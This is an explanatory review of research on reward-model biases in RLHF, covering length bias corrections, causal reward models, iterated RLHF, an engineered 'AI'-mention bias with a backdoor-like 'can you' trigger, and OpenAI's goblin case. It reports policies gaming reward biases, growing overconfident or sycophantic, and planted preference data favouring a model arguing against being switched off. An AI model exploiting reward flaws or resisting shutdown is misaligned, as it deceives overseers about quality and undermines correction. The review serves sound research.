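On explicit questions, discrimination grew from the starting point by 0.011 with the ordinary reward model and by 0.002 with either penalty. Most of the growth disappeared, although the numbers are small. On implicit questions, the average fell even with the ordinary reward model, but a single bias can grow while the average falls. With the conditional penalty, the score for age fell from 0.523 to 0.060, while the score for gender rose from 0.227 to 0.264.

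Reducing a bias sometimes lowered accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative, using data in which every positive review mentioned a particular subject. When the subject was restaurant prices, the conditional penalty cut the bias from 18.9 to 0.5, and accuracy rose. When it was comedy in film reviews, the penalty cut the bias from 20.1 to 8.0, but accuracy on reviews that did not mention comedy fell from 70% to 58%.

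Wang and colleagues studied length bias by comparing dozens of PPO runs, and both versions of their penalty outperformed an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. They also had reward models rank 50 responses to each prompt, and stronger versions of their penalty moved shorter responses up the ranking.

### Splitting what the reward model records

Developers can't write a penalty for a specific bias if they don't know to expect it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a reward model designed to separate the causes of quality from everything else without anyone naming the features. It extends InfoRM's bottleneck by splitting the representation of each response into two parts. The reward depends only on the "causal" part, which has 128 numbers. The "non-causal" part has 512 and is meant to hold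 features such as length and style.

Three training objectives shape the split. As in InfoRM, the causal part has to predict the labels while carrying little other information. A small network must be able to reconstruct the original embedding from the two parts together, so information removed from one part tends to move to the other. Another small network is trained to predict the labels from the non-causal part, while the encoder is trained to make this prediction fail.

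This last pressure can push a spurious feature into the causal part if the feature predicts the labels. If raters prefer longer responses, for example, length in the non-causal part helps to predict their choices, so training pushes it out of that part. Reconstruction then favours recording length in the causal part, where it also lowers the preference loss. In effect, "causal" means "predicts the labels", so the objective alone gives no reason to expect a widely shared bias to end up in the non-causal part.

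CausalRM nevertheless did well on a planted bias. Yang and colleagues added a stock opening to 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected responses in the training data, then tested the reward models on pairs where the opening appeared at random. Compared with training on clean data, average accuracy on Anthropic's preference data fell by 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM. CausalRM (70.6%) was also more accurate than a reward model with Wang and colleagues' penalty (67.1%), even though the planted opening was specified in that penalty.

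On mathematics problems, CausalRM's average reward barely changed with solution length. The ordinary reward models in this test tended to penalise long solutions, the opposite of the usual length bias.

Both tests examined only the reward model. Yang and colleagues also tuned policies with PPO, but measured only their quality. Accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems averaged 74.0% with CausalRM, 67.8% with an ordinary reward model and 48.0% with InfoRM, partly because the InfoRM policy increasingly left out the required format for the final answer. In dialogue, a Qwen model judged the CausalRM policy better than the ordinary one in 55% of comparisons and worse in 12%. Yang and colleagues did not report the policies' response lengths or use of stock phrases, so these experiments do not show whether the reward model's resistance to bias persisted during optimisation.

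### When quality and the bias do not come apart

All five designs need responses in which quality and the bias vary separately. RRM creates them by moving responses to other prompts, which separates surface features from relevance but not from accuracy or depth. Crome needs a language model that can identify what makes an answer good and change one quality without changing the rest. Wang and colleagues' penalty needs the feature to be specified, and enough good and bad responses at each of its values. Yang and colleagues state that CausalRM assumes the causes of quality are separable from spurious features, and Kim and colleagues make the same assumption about content and length.

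The assumption is reasonable for a stock opening, which a developer can add or delete without changing the answer. It is less reliable for length. Removing padding doesn't make an answer worse, but shortening a proof in which every step is necessary does. A language model asked to shorten such a proof will drop a step, and labelling the two versions as a tie would teach the reward model that the step has no value.

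Even if the separation succeeded, a feature that accompanies the policy's best answers would still grow. The 2026 comparison that tested InfoRM on this kind of bias also tested RRM.

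## What happens when one named bias, such as length, is removed from the reward?

A developer who knows that a reward model favours length can correct the reward directly. The simplest way is to subtract a fixed amount for every extra word. Other methods train the reward model to score length separately, estimate the effect of length from scored responses, or remove that effect from the model's internal representation.

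All four methods can reduce length bias, and policies tuned with the corrected rewards have often produced better as well as shorter responses. But a correction that removes the bias on average can leave it in place, or reverse it, among responses to the same prompt. In one reinforcement-learning experiment, a length penalty shortened the responses, but the policy became more confident and less accurate.

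### Fixed penalties

A fixed penalty changes the reward to

r(x, y) − α × length

Choosing α is difficult. Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 points for every 100 words. A penalty of 0.3 points per 100 words cancels this exactly. If a second model's scores are ten times larger, it adds 3 points, so the same penalty removes only a tenth of the bias. If a third model adds only 0.1 points, the penalty makes it favour shorter responses by 0.2 points per 100 words.

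Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, subtracted 0.001 points per character from the scores of 33 public reward models. The average size of the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.29 to 0.21. The penalty was too weak to matter for some models and made others prefer short responses.

The right length penalty can also change during training. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) notes that the relationship between reward and length shifts as the policy's responses change, and that a fixed penalty can cancel only a linear relationship.

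### A length head that the developer discards

ODIN gives the reward model two scoring heads on the same base model, one for quality and one for length. During training, the sum of the two scores has to predict the raters' choices. An additional loss separates the heads:

|correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length

This loss is lowest when the quality score is unrelated to length and the length score tracks length perfectly. Another term pushes the two heads' weights towards right angles to each other, so that the heads use different parts of the representation. The developer then discards the length head and tunes the policy on the quality score alone.

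Chen and colleagues trained ODIN on about 22,000 examples from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that people wrote and rated. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

Some length bias remained. Where raters had preferred the shorter response, accuracy rose from 39% to 45%, which is still worse than guessing. Where they had preferred the longer one, ODIN's accuracy was 82%. Raters preferred the longer response in 66% of pairs, so ODIN must have favoured the longer response in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. A reward can be uncorrelated with length overall and still favour longer responses within pairs, because the correlation mixes responses to different prompts, while each pair contains two responses to the same prompt.

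Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to tune Vicuna-7B under many different settings, with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm. They used GPT-4 to compare the tuned policies with the starting policy, then found the best score at each average length. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, ODIN beat the ordinary reward model with both algorithms, even though the ordinary model's runs included length penalties and limits on extreme rewards. In a separate comparison with matched settings, a length penalty helped, but less than ODIN did. Raising the KL coefficient also limited length, but it lowered the score. Eight students who compared responses of similar length preferred those from the ODIN policies.

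This shows that ODIN gave better answers at a given length, but not that length stopped growing. The starting policy averaged 220 tokens, and the ODIN policies chosen for benchmark tests averaged 230, 245 and 260. Chen and colleagues chose these policies to match the lengths of other policies, so the figures don't show how much length grew in a typical run. Length was the only spurious feature they tracked.

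### Estimating the bias from scored responses

Post-hoc calibration needs only a set of responses that the reward model has already scored. Huang and colleagues treat each score as the sum of true quality and a bias that depends on length. If true quality has the same average at every length, any trend in the scores must come from the bias. The corrected reward is therefore

r(x, y) − average score of responses of similar length

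The method estimates this average with local regression. For each length, it fits a straight line to the scores of responses of similar length, giving the closest ones the most weight, and takes the line's value at that length. It then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. The resulting curve can bend, so the method can correct a bias that is strong among short responses and weak among long ones. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

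Calibration cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.29 to 0.02 across the same 33 reward models. Applying a fixed penalty and then calibrating the result raised accuracy on RewardBench by 3.1 points on average.

Huang and colleagues also tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it with DPO, using preference pairs that a reward model picked from five responses per prompt. With the original rewards, average length rose from 1,967 characters to about 2,400 for Llama, and from 1,521 to between 2,106 and 2,365 for Gemma. They report that, compared with the original rewards, the calibrated rewards preserved length and raised the length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama and 7 for Gemma. A fixed penalty also worked well in this test.

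This is some of the better evidence that a correction can stop length from growing, because it includes the starting lengths. But, as in the RRM experiments, DPO put limited pressure on the reward model. Calibration, like Wang and colleagues' penalty, can remove credit that longer answers deserve.

### Deleting a direction inside the reward model

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) correct the reward model's internal representation instead of its scores. Their method, mechanistic reward shaping, uses a linear probe to find a direction in that representation that represents the bias, then removes it before the model computes the score.

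To find the direction for length, they gave the reward model verbose and concise correct solutions to the same mathematics problems. They averaged the model's final hidden state, a long list of numbers, over each group and took the difference between the averages. Scaled to length 1, this difference is the direction p. The correction replaces each hidden state h with

h − (p·h)p

The number p·h measures how far the hidden state points in the verbose direction. Most reward models compute the score as a weighted sum, w·h, so the correction subtracts (w·p) × (p·h) from the score. Suppose p·h is 3 for a verbose solution and 1 for a concise one. Verbosity then puts the verbose solution 0.8 points ahead if w·p is 0.4, or 0.8 points behind if w·p is −0.4. The correction removes this gap in both cases.

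The same procedure can therefore correct a reward model that penalises length, as several recent ones do. Fein and colleagues tested four strong recent reward models, three from the Skywork family and one from AllenAI, and an older one based on DeBERTa. They found five kinds of bias.

| Bias | What they found | Effect of deleting a direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The DeBERTa model favoured verbose solutions, while several newer models favoured concise wrong solutions over verbose correct ones | Smaller bias |
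| Uncertainty | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer expressed doubt | Smaller bias in all five models |
| Position | Results varied by 2% to 28% with the position of the correct answer | Smaller bias in three models |
| Sycophancy | Models favoured a user's wrong answer on 24% to 63% of questions they could otherwise answer | Less agreement with wrong answers, but with other losses such as less agreement with right ones |
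| Model style | Rewards correlated weakly with how closely a response resembled particular language models' writing | Judged too complex for this method |

Removing the length direction reduced general accuracy only slightly, from an average of 70.1% to 69.3% on RewardBench 2. But removing a direction can also remove useful information. Fein and colleagues tested whether the reward models preferred statements of high confidence when the answer was correct. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. Removing only half of each direction avoided this loss.

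### Bias across prompts and within them

Lamparth and colleagues tested calibration and the linear probe on these five reward models using Best-of-N, with 64 responses per prompt from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They fitted both corrections on one set of prompts and tested them on another.

On AlpacaEval, calibration cut the average size of the reward-length correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 when the responses to all prompts were pooled. But Best-of-N only compares responses to the same prompt, so the next table shows the average correlation within prompts. It also shows the length-controlled win rate of each corrected model's selections against the original model's, where 50% means no change.

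| Reward model | Correlation, original | Correlation, calibrated | Correlation, probe | Win rate, calibrated | Win rate, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

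Calibration worked well for the DeBERTa model. For the three Skywork models, it turned a preference for longer responses into a preference for shorter ones, and for two of them the new bias was larger than the old one. The AllenAI model already favoured shorter responses, and calibration strengthened that preference.

Correcting for length can create a bias in a reward model that had none. Suppose a factual question has responses of 100 and 200 words, which both score 1, and an essay question has responses of 500 and 600 words, which both score 3. The model ignores length within each question, but a straight line fitted to all four responses rises by about 0.47 points per 100 words. After that trend is subtracted, the longer response to each question scores about 0.47 points lower than the shorter one.

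On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, calibration increased length bias instead of reducing it. The four recent models had almost no length bias within prompts before calibration, with correlations between −0.024 and 0.030, but afterwards the correlations were between 0.074 and 0.146. One possible reason is that harder problems have longer solutions and lower scores, so length appears to lower scores when all the problems are pooled. The AllenAI model's accuracy fell by 3.6 points, while the accuracy of the other four changed by 0.6 points or less.

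The probe did better, probably because its direction comes from long and short responses to the same prompt, so differences between prompts largely cancel. On AlpacaEval, it moved all five correlations towards zero and improved the win rate for four of the five models, but it lowered the AllenAI model's win rate further than calibration did. On GSM8K, it raised the DeBERTa model's accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4% and changed the other four models' accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

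These results warrant some caution because most win rates are within two points of 50%, and a smaller correlation did not reliably mean better selections. For example, Skywork-Qwen 0.6B had the strongest reversed bias after calibration, yet its win rate rose. Lamparth and colleagues used calibration at its default strength, although Huang and colleagues let developers adjust it. Fein and Lamparth also co-wrote both the paper that introduced the probe and the paper with this comparison, so the comparison is not an independent test of the probe.

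### A length penalty under GRPO

The clearest evidence that pressure can move to another bias comes from a reinforcement-learning experiment by Lamparth and colleagues. They tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against one of the Skywork reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and used the reward

r(x, y) − λ × (number of tokens)/100

They trained with λ set to 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value. Each run lasted 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, a general instruction dataset, with a KL coefficient of 0.02.

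They then tested the policies on questions outside the training data. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, each policy gave an answer and estimated the probability that it was correct. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. To measure sycophancy, they challenged each policy's correct answers and counted how often it switched to a wrong one. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

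| Measure | Before GRPO | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
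| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

The penalty worked as intended on length. Compared with λ = 0, stated confidence was higher at λ = 8 and TriviaQA accuracy was 15 points lower, and Lamparth and colleagues report both changes as significant. Confidence also predicted correctness less well. The measure of this fell from 0.72 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. MMLU accuracy stayed about the same, and sycophancy did not change significantly.

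Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their starting levels, so the damage came from adding the penalty. Without it, average length rose only from 192 tokens to 204, so there was little growth to prevent. Training cut responses off at 256 tokens, which may have held length down.

A penalty of λ = 4 returned length to about its starting level, and its side effects were too small to distinguish from chance with four seeds. The clear harm appeared at λ = 8, which pushed responses well below their original length. The experiment therefore shows that a strong penalty can do damage, but not that a penalty just large enough to stop length growth would.

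### Confidence, hedging and the cost of short answers

Lamparth and colleagues use the term "bias substitution" for this outcome, in which the policy exploits another bias once the first no longer raises the reward. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedging. A phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" takes about ten tokens, so dropping it avoids a penalty of about 0.8 points at λ = 8. Fein and colleagues found that reward models also tend to score confident answers higher, so leaving out the doubt raises the reward in two ways. This confident style could then carry over to the probabilities the policy states on TriviaQA.

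This is plausible, but Lamparth and colleagues did not test it. They did not count hedges in the responses or check whether the reward model scored the tuned policy's responses higher for confidence. A stated probability of 84% takes no fewer tokens than 80%, so the penalty does not directly reward higher numbers.

Removing "I think" from a correct answer doesn't make it wrong, so hedging also can't easily explain the fall in accuracy. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 at λ = 0 and by 0.43 at λ = 8. Most of that 0.19 increase came from lower accuracy (0.15) rather than higher confidence (0.04).

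Shorter answers could themselves explain part of the drop, because a model that has learned to write less may skip working or useful detail and so make more mistakes. The unchanged MMLU result does not rule this out, since an MMLU answer is a single letter that no penalty can shorten. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments by Bu and colleagues (2025) in which two existing ways of reducing length bias, one of them a two-head design, more than doubled a reward model's failures on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response.

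However, TriviaQA answers are usually only a few words long, so shortening them removes little detail. Loss of detail also wouldn't explain why confidence rose. The strong penalty may have damaged the policy more generally, or made it decline to answer more often, which the experiment did not measure.

Training a policy on the length penalty without the reward model would help separate these explanations. If accuracy fell just as far, the reward model's preference for confidence could not be the main cause. A comparison with an untuned model instructed to answer briefly would show how much accuracy is lost through brevity itself.

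Some evidence suggests that optimisation pressure can move to features other than confidence. When Miao and colleagues (2025) used a fixed length penalty with PPO, the policy's win rate still fell late in training, and some responses became excessively cautious. They gave examples of these responses but did not compare how often they occurred with and without the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues also analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to people who described a conflict in which other readers had judged them at fault. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter, after allowing for the model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophancy too. It did not measurably do so in the GRPO experiment, but the policy there already abandoned most of its correct answers when challenged, which left less room for an increase.

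## What happened when three robust designs faced a bias tied to quality?

A feature that accompanies a policy's best answers is a hard case for the designs described so far, because even an accurate reward model will favour answers that have it. Hahm and colleagues built a policy with such a feature and optimised it against three robust designs. InfoRM limits what the reward model records about a response, WARM averages the weights of several reward models, and RRM adds training pairs made from responses to other prompts.

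The feature became more common with all three designs. Under PPO, its frequency rose less with InfoRM and RRM than with WARM, but the answers also improved less, so these two designs may mostly have slowed the optimisation.

### A policy whose better answers mention "AI"

Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model from Alibaba, on two kinds of answer written by GPT-4.1-mini. The first kind was accurate and safe, and mentioned "AI" in almost every sentence. The second kind told the user to do something harmful, and GPT-4.1-mini had no instruction to mention AI in those answers.

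After this training, the policy gave a mix of both kinds of answer to prompts containing "can you" and mostly harmful answers to other prompts. At the start of optimisation, 19.4% of its answers mentioned AI.

GPT-4.1 then ranked four of the policy's answers to each prompt, and Hahm and colleagues turned the rankings into preference pairs.

| Which response mentions "AI" | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
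| Only the preferred one | 41.21% |
| Both | 3.12% |
| Neither | 55.55% |
| Only the rejected one | 0.12% |

When only one response in a pair contained the word "AI", that response won about 343 times for every loss (41.21 to 0.12). These labels are correct, since a safe and accurate answer should beat a harmful one.

People mostly agreed with GPT-4.1. Hahm and colleagues recruited 20 participants, who each picked the best and worst of four answers to 50 prompts. The best answer mentioned AI and the worst did not in 36% of cases, while the reverse happened in 1.3%.

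### Growth under PPO and Best-of-N

Hahm and colleagues set the KL coefficient β to 0.001, which barely limits how much PPO can change the policy, and ran the main set-up with two random seeds. With a standard reward model, the bias rate rose from 19.4% to 100%. In their example, the answers changed from harmful to helpful over the same period, so a developer watching only quality would have thought the run was successful. DPO also drove the bias rate towards 100%.

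Best-of-N raised the rate from 20% to 60% at N = 16. It probably stopped there because it can only select from answers the policy already gives. On many prompts without "can you", all 16 sampled answers may lack the word. PPO changes the policy, so it can make the word appear in answers to those prompts too.

None of the three robust designs stopped the bias from growing under PPO or Best-of-N. Under PPO, the bias rate rose fastest with WARM and reached 100%, and the win rate then climbed above 90%. With InfoRM, the bias rate peaked at 59% and the win rate reached 64%. With RRM, the figures were 67% and 70%. Under Best-of-N, the three designs were almost indistinguishable, and the bias rate and win rate rose together as N increased.

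### Less bias or less optimisation?

The policy tuned with InfoRM had a much lower peak, at 59% compared with 100%, but it also improved much less than the one tuned with WARM.

One way to compare the designs is by how much the bias rate rose for each point gained in win rate. The initial policy has a bias rate of 19.4% and a win rate of 50% against itself. With InfoRM, the bias rate rose by 39.6 points and the win rate by 14, a ratio of about 2.8.

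| Reward model | Highest bias rate | Win rate | Points of bias per point of win rate | Win rate expected from the bias alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% | 2.8 | 70% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% | 2.4 | 74% |
| WARM | 100% | Above 90% | At most 2.0 | 90% |

By this measure, InfoRM and RRM did no better than WARM.

The last column comes from a simple model of the experiment. Suppose an answer with "AI" always beats an answer without it, and two answers of the same kind are equally likely to win. Suppose also that PPO changes only how often the policy gives each kind. Then

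win rate = 50% + ½ × (rise in the bias rate)

A rise from 19.4% to 100% would give a win rate of 90.3%, close to WARM's result. If a reward model had led the policy to give good answers without the word, the win rate would be higher than this formula predicts. It was lower with InfoRM and RRM, so these figures provide no evidence that either design did so.

The comparison is rough, for two reasons. First, the highest bias rate and the win rate may come from different checkpoints, which are versions of the policy saved during training. If InfoRM's bias rate was below about 47% when its win rate was 64%, it gained less than 2 points of bias per point of win rate, and the ranking could reverse. Second, WARM's win rate kept rising after its bias rate reached the maximum of 100%, which makes its ratio of bias gain to win-rate gain misleadingly low. If WARM's bias rate had reached 100% at a win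 rate of 80%, its ratio up to that point would have been 2.7.

The KL penalty does not explain why InfoRM and RRM stopped short of 100%. On the initial policy's answers, all three reward models scored those with "AI" at least 4.7 points higher on average than those without it. With β at 0.001, the exponential formula from the first section multiplies the odds of the word by e^4700 or more, so the exact optimum has a bias rate of practically 100% under each design. Unless the gap shrank greatly during training, the InfoRM and RRM runs either stalled or ended before reaching that optimum.

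InfoRM held the policy back in the mathematics experiment by Yang and colleagues, but not on the helpfulness prompts that Miao and colleagues used.

### The word and the quality that came with it

A reward model can favour answers with "AI" because it rewards the word itself or because those answers are better. Measurements by Hahm and colleagues help separate these causes. They had GPT-4.1-mini write pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, identical except that one mentioned AI often. They scored both responses with each reward model, and also scored the policy's own answers. The next table shows the average score with the word minus the average score without it.

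| Reward model | Gap on matched pairs | Matched pairs in which "AI" scored higher | Gap on the policy's answers | The same gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.61 | 77% | 8.48 | 2.2 |
| InfoRM | 0.60 | 87% | 5.24 | 2.3 |
| WARM | 0.64 | 97% | 4.74 | 2.2 |
| RRM | 0.27 | 63% | 5.08 | 2.1 |

For the standard reward model, the word alone adds about 0.6 points, while the full gap on the policy's answers is about 8.5 points. If the word adds about the same amount on both sets of responses, more than 90% of the gap comes from quality. Removing all credit for the word would therefore have made little difference at this stage.

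The last column also explains why the designs gave such similar results under Best-of-N, which depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers. The robust designs have smaller gaps in points, but their scores are also less spread out. Relative to that spread, the gap is nearly the same for all four models, so they select much the same answers.

InfoRM kept rewarding the word because the word matched the preference label in 99.7% of the pairs whose responses differed in their use of it. At the setting Miao and colleagues prefer, a feature needs to match the label in only about 66% of such pairs for InfoRM to keep it.

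WARM also kept giving credit for the word, since a pattern this regular is easy to learn in every training run. Its scores on the matched pairs varied less than the standard model's (standard deviation 0.97 versus 1.68), but the credit for the word stayed the same, so the word determined the outcome of more comparisons.

RRM came closest to working as intended. In its enlarged training set, 10.32% of pairs mentioned AI only in the preferred response, and 4.11% only in the rejected one. This reduced the ratio from 343:1 to about 2.5:1, and the reward for using the word fell by more than half. The bias rate still rose to 67% under PPO, because RRM also learned, correctly, that the policy's answers with "AI" were better.

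### Changing one condition at a time

If quality drives the growth, the word "AI" should spread even under a reward model that penalises it. Hahm and colleagues tested this with four public reward models that were not trained on the policy's preference data: Skywork-Reward, SARM, URM and QRM. On the matched pairs, these models scored the response with "AI" higher only 13% to 30% of the time. Hahm and colleagues call the models unbiased, but the models penalise the word.

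The bias rate still grew under Best-of-N with all four reward models. Skywork-Reward penalised the word "AI" by about 4.5 points on matched pairs. This penalty was far too small to matter, because the model still scored the policy's answers containing "AI" about 31 points higher than the policy's other answers.

This experiment used only Best-of-N, which cannot produce a good answer without the word if the policy never samples one. PPO might do better with the same reward models. It could first learn to give good answers and then to leave out the word, since both changes raise the reward.

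The other controls varied the policy, the strength of the link to quality and the source of the bias.

| Condition | Method | Bias rate before | Bias rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with "AI" only slightly better | Best of 16 | 11.0% | 33.2% |
| Answers with and without "AI" about equally good | Best of 16 | Not stated | No increase |
| No "can you" trigger in the policy's training | Best of 16 | 45.4% | 97.2% |
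| Llama-3.1-8B in place of Qwen2.5-7B | Best of 16 | 24.4% | 78.2% |
| Ordinary Qwen3-4B policy, biased reward model | PPO | 10.0% | 21.4% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.2-3B policy, biased reward model | PPO | 11.0% | 15.0% |

The first two rows give the clearest evidence that the link to quality matters, because the rate tripled with a weak link and did not rise without one.

A small advantage can have this effect because a preference label records only which response won, so the Bradley-Terry model infers the size of an advantage from how reliably it wins. In the preference data for the weak link, only the preferred response mentioned AI in 22.56% of pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.66%. That is 34 wins for every loss, because the judge nearly always noticed the improvement, even though it was slight. If the word were the only difference between the responses, this ratio would correspond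 to a reward gap of about 3.5 points, more than half the gap of about 5.8 for the main experiment, where the improvement was much larger and the ratio was 343 to 1.

The third row rules out the trigger phrase as the cause. Hahm and colleagues had included the phrase to imitate a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only certain inputs activate. Without the phrase, the policy mentioned AI in about half of its answers to every kind of prompt, and Best-of-N then raised the rate to almost 100%.

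The last two rows isolate the effect of rewarding the word "AI" itself. Hahm and colleagues took two ordinary policies whose answers with "AI" did not seem better than those without it, and tuned them against reward models trained on the original, biased preference data. The bias rate rose in both cases, though far less than in the main experiment. These figures come from the checkpoint with the highest win rate, so they do not show how far the rate would eventually have risen.

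To check that the word was not linked to quality in the ordinary policies, Hahm and colleagues ran Best-of-N using SARM to score quality. The bias rate fell slightly between 4 and 16 draws, from 15.6% to 13.4% for the Qwen policy and from 17.6% to 14.8% for the Llama policy. But SARM was one of the models that penalised the word, so its scores could have hidden a small quality advantage. Some of the growth under PPO may therefore have come from that advantage.

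Finally, Hahm and colleagues diluted the biased data, pairs in which only the preferred response mentioned AI, with Anthropic's preference data. They trained a reward model on the mixture and ran Best-of-N. When the biased pairs made up 5% of the data, the bias grew about as much as with the original set. Such a small share can be enough if the two responses in the other pairs rarely differ in whether they mention AI, because those pairs then provide little evidence against the bias.

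The same pattern appeared with nine other biases, including sexist claims, praise for militarism, promotion of Nike and Tesla, and arguments by the model against being switched off. For each bias, only the preferred response was biased in 32% to 43% of the preference pairs, and only the rejected response was biased in at most 1.5%.

### Retraining the reward model on the policy's new answers

A developer can also collect new preference data on the tuned policy's responses, retrain the reward model and optimise again. This procedure, called iterated or iterative RLHF, targets the reward model's errors on responses unlike those in its training data.

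*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied overoptimisation across four rounds of RLHF on AlpacaFarm instructions, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human raters. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point, but in later rounds it stayed positive at similar distances. The best results came from training each new reward model on the preference data from all rounds so far and restarting the policy from its original weights. A policy that continued from the previous round could not recover from earlier overoptimisation.

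Gains became smaller after three rounds, and every variant still showed a little overoptimisation after four. Averaging the scores or the weights of the successive reward models did not improve significantly on using the latest one. Wolf and colleagues measured gold scores and did not track any particular feature.

Hahm and colleagues applied the same procedure to their policy. After each round, they used the best-performing policy to generate four answers to each of 2,560 new prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers, and the researchers added the resulting pairs to the existing data. They then trained a new reward model and ran reinforcement learning again from the initial policy.

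In the second and third rounds, the bias rate rose about as quickly as in the first. It rose more slowly in the fourth and far less in the fifth. The win rate also improved more slowly in the fifth round, so the old trade-off between limiting bias and improving the win rate returned.

The composition of the preference data helps to explain this.

| Which response mentions "AI" | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
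|---|---|---|---|
| Only the preferred one | 41.21% | 22.48% | 16.88% |
| Both | 3.12% | 49.69% | 64.52% |
| Neither | 55.55% | 27.77% | 18.56% |
| Only the rejected one | 0.12% | 0.06% | 0.04% |

By the end of each early round, the best policy mentioned AI in nearly every answer, so most new pairs had the word in both answers. Hahm and colleagues conclude that the data became less biased, and the share of pairs in which the word could be credited did fall by more than half.

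However, in all five rounds, when only one response in a pair contained "AI", that response still won more than 300 times for every loss. The new data diluted the evidence in favour of the word without adding any against it. Shapira and colleagues' result on mixed pairs implies that a reward model that fitted the preferences exactly would still have favoured the word in round five.

Only good answers without the word could provide evidence against it, and the tuned policy had stopped producing them. This is a general weakness of collecting data from a policy that has already converged on a feature. A developer could address this by asking the policy or another model for answers that avoid the feature, then adding them to the comparisons. Hahm and colleagues did not try this.

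### Detecting two kinds of answer

Instead of trying to prevent a bias from growing, a developer might look for signs that a policy's highest-reward answers share a feature. Hahm and colleagues sampled 512 answers to each of 200 prompts and tested whether the answers formed two separate groups in the model's internal representation, one with high rewards and one with low rewards.

The test flagged 50 prompts for the engineered policy and two for an ordinary one. Among the flagged prompts, "can you" was the most common two-word phrase, so the test could help a developer discover an unknown trigger. It was less reliable for individual prompts. About 56% of those it flagged did not contain the trigger, and it missed 44% of the prompts that did. Hahm and colleagues suggest that the reward model also separates better and worse answers within the harmful kind, and that this separation can look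 like two groups.

The method depends on answers falling into distinct groups. Length varies gradually, so if a policy's better answers tend to be longer, its answers might not form such groups.

### How far the result applies to ordinary policies

The three designs can reasonably be defended on the grounds that Hahm and colleagues created the link between the word and quality on purpose, and made it extreme by using a choice between safe and harmful answers. They say it remains an open question whether such a link arises in ordinary training. Few developers would start reinforcement learning from a policy that gives harmful answers most of the time.

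The designs also target errors unrelated to quality, and none is claimed to stop a feature that comes with better answers. A reward model is meant to prefer those answers, and a developer would rather deploy a policy that mentions AI too often than one that gives harmful advice.

Slower growth also has some value when a developer trains for a fixed number of steps and stops early, provided the policy is already good enough by then. InfoRM or RRM would leave that policy with less of the bias than WARM. A developer who instead trains until the policy reaches a target win rate loses most of this advantage. By the simple formula above, a policy with a 64% win rate would have a bias rate of about 47%, no worse than what InfoRM is known to have achieved.

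The weak-link control limits this defence, because its answers with "AI" were only slightly better than the others, yet their share still tripled under the mild pressure of Best-of-16. But Hahm and colleagues did not report the robust designs' results for the weak link, so it is unclear whether InfoRM or RRM would do better where the word itself accounts for more of the reward. No independent replication of the comparison appears to have been published by October 2026.

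### Related cases

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the closest known case in a deployed system, in which the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The mentions were most common in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. These responses made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so a Nerdy response was about 78 times as likely as any other to contribute a mention.

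OpenAI traced the habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality's playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets its researchers checked, the reward scored outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same task without them. Mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt as in answers with it, even though the reward applied only with the prompt. OpenAI later trained further models on some of the model's outputs, which reinforced the habit.

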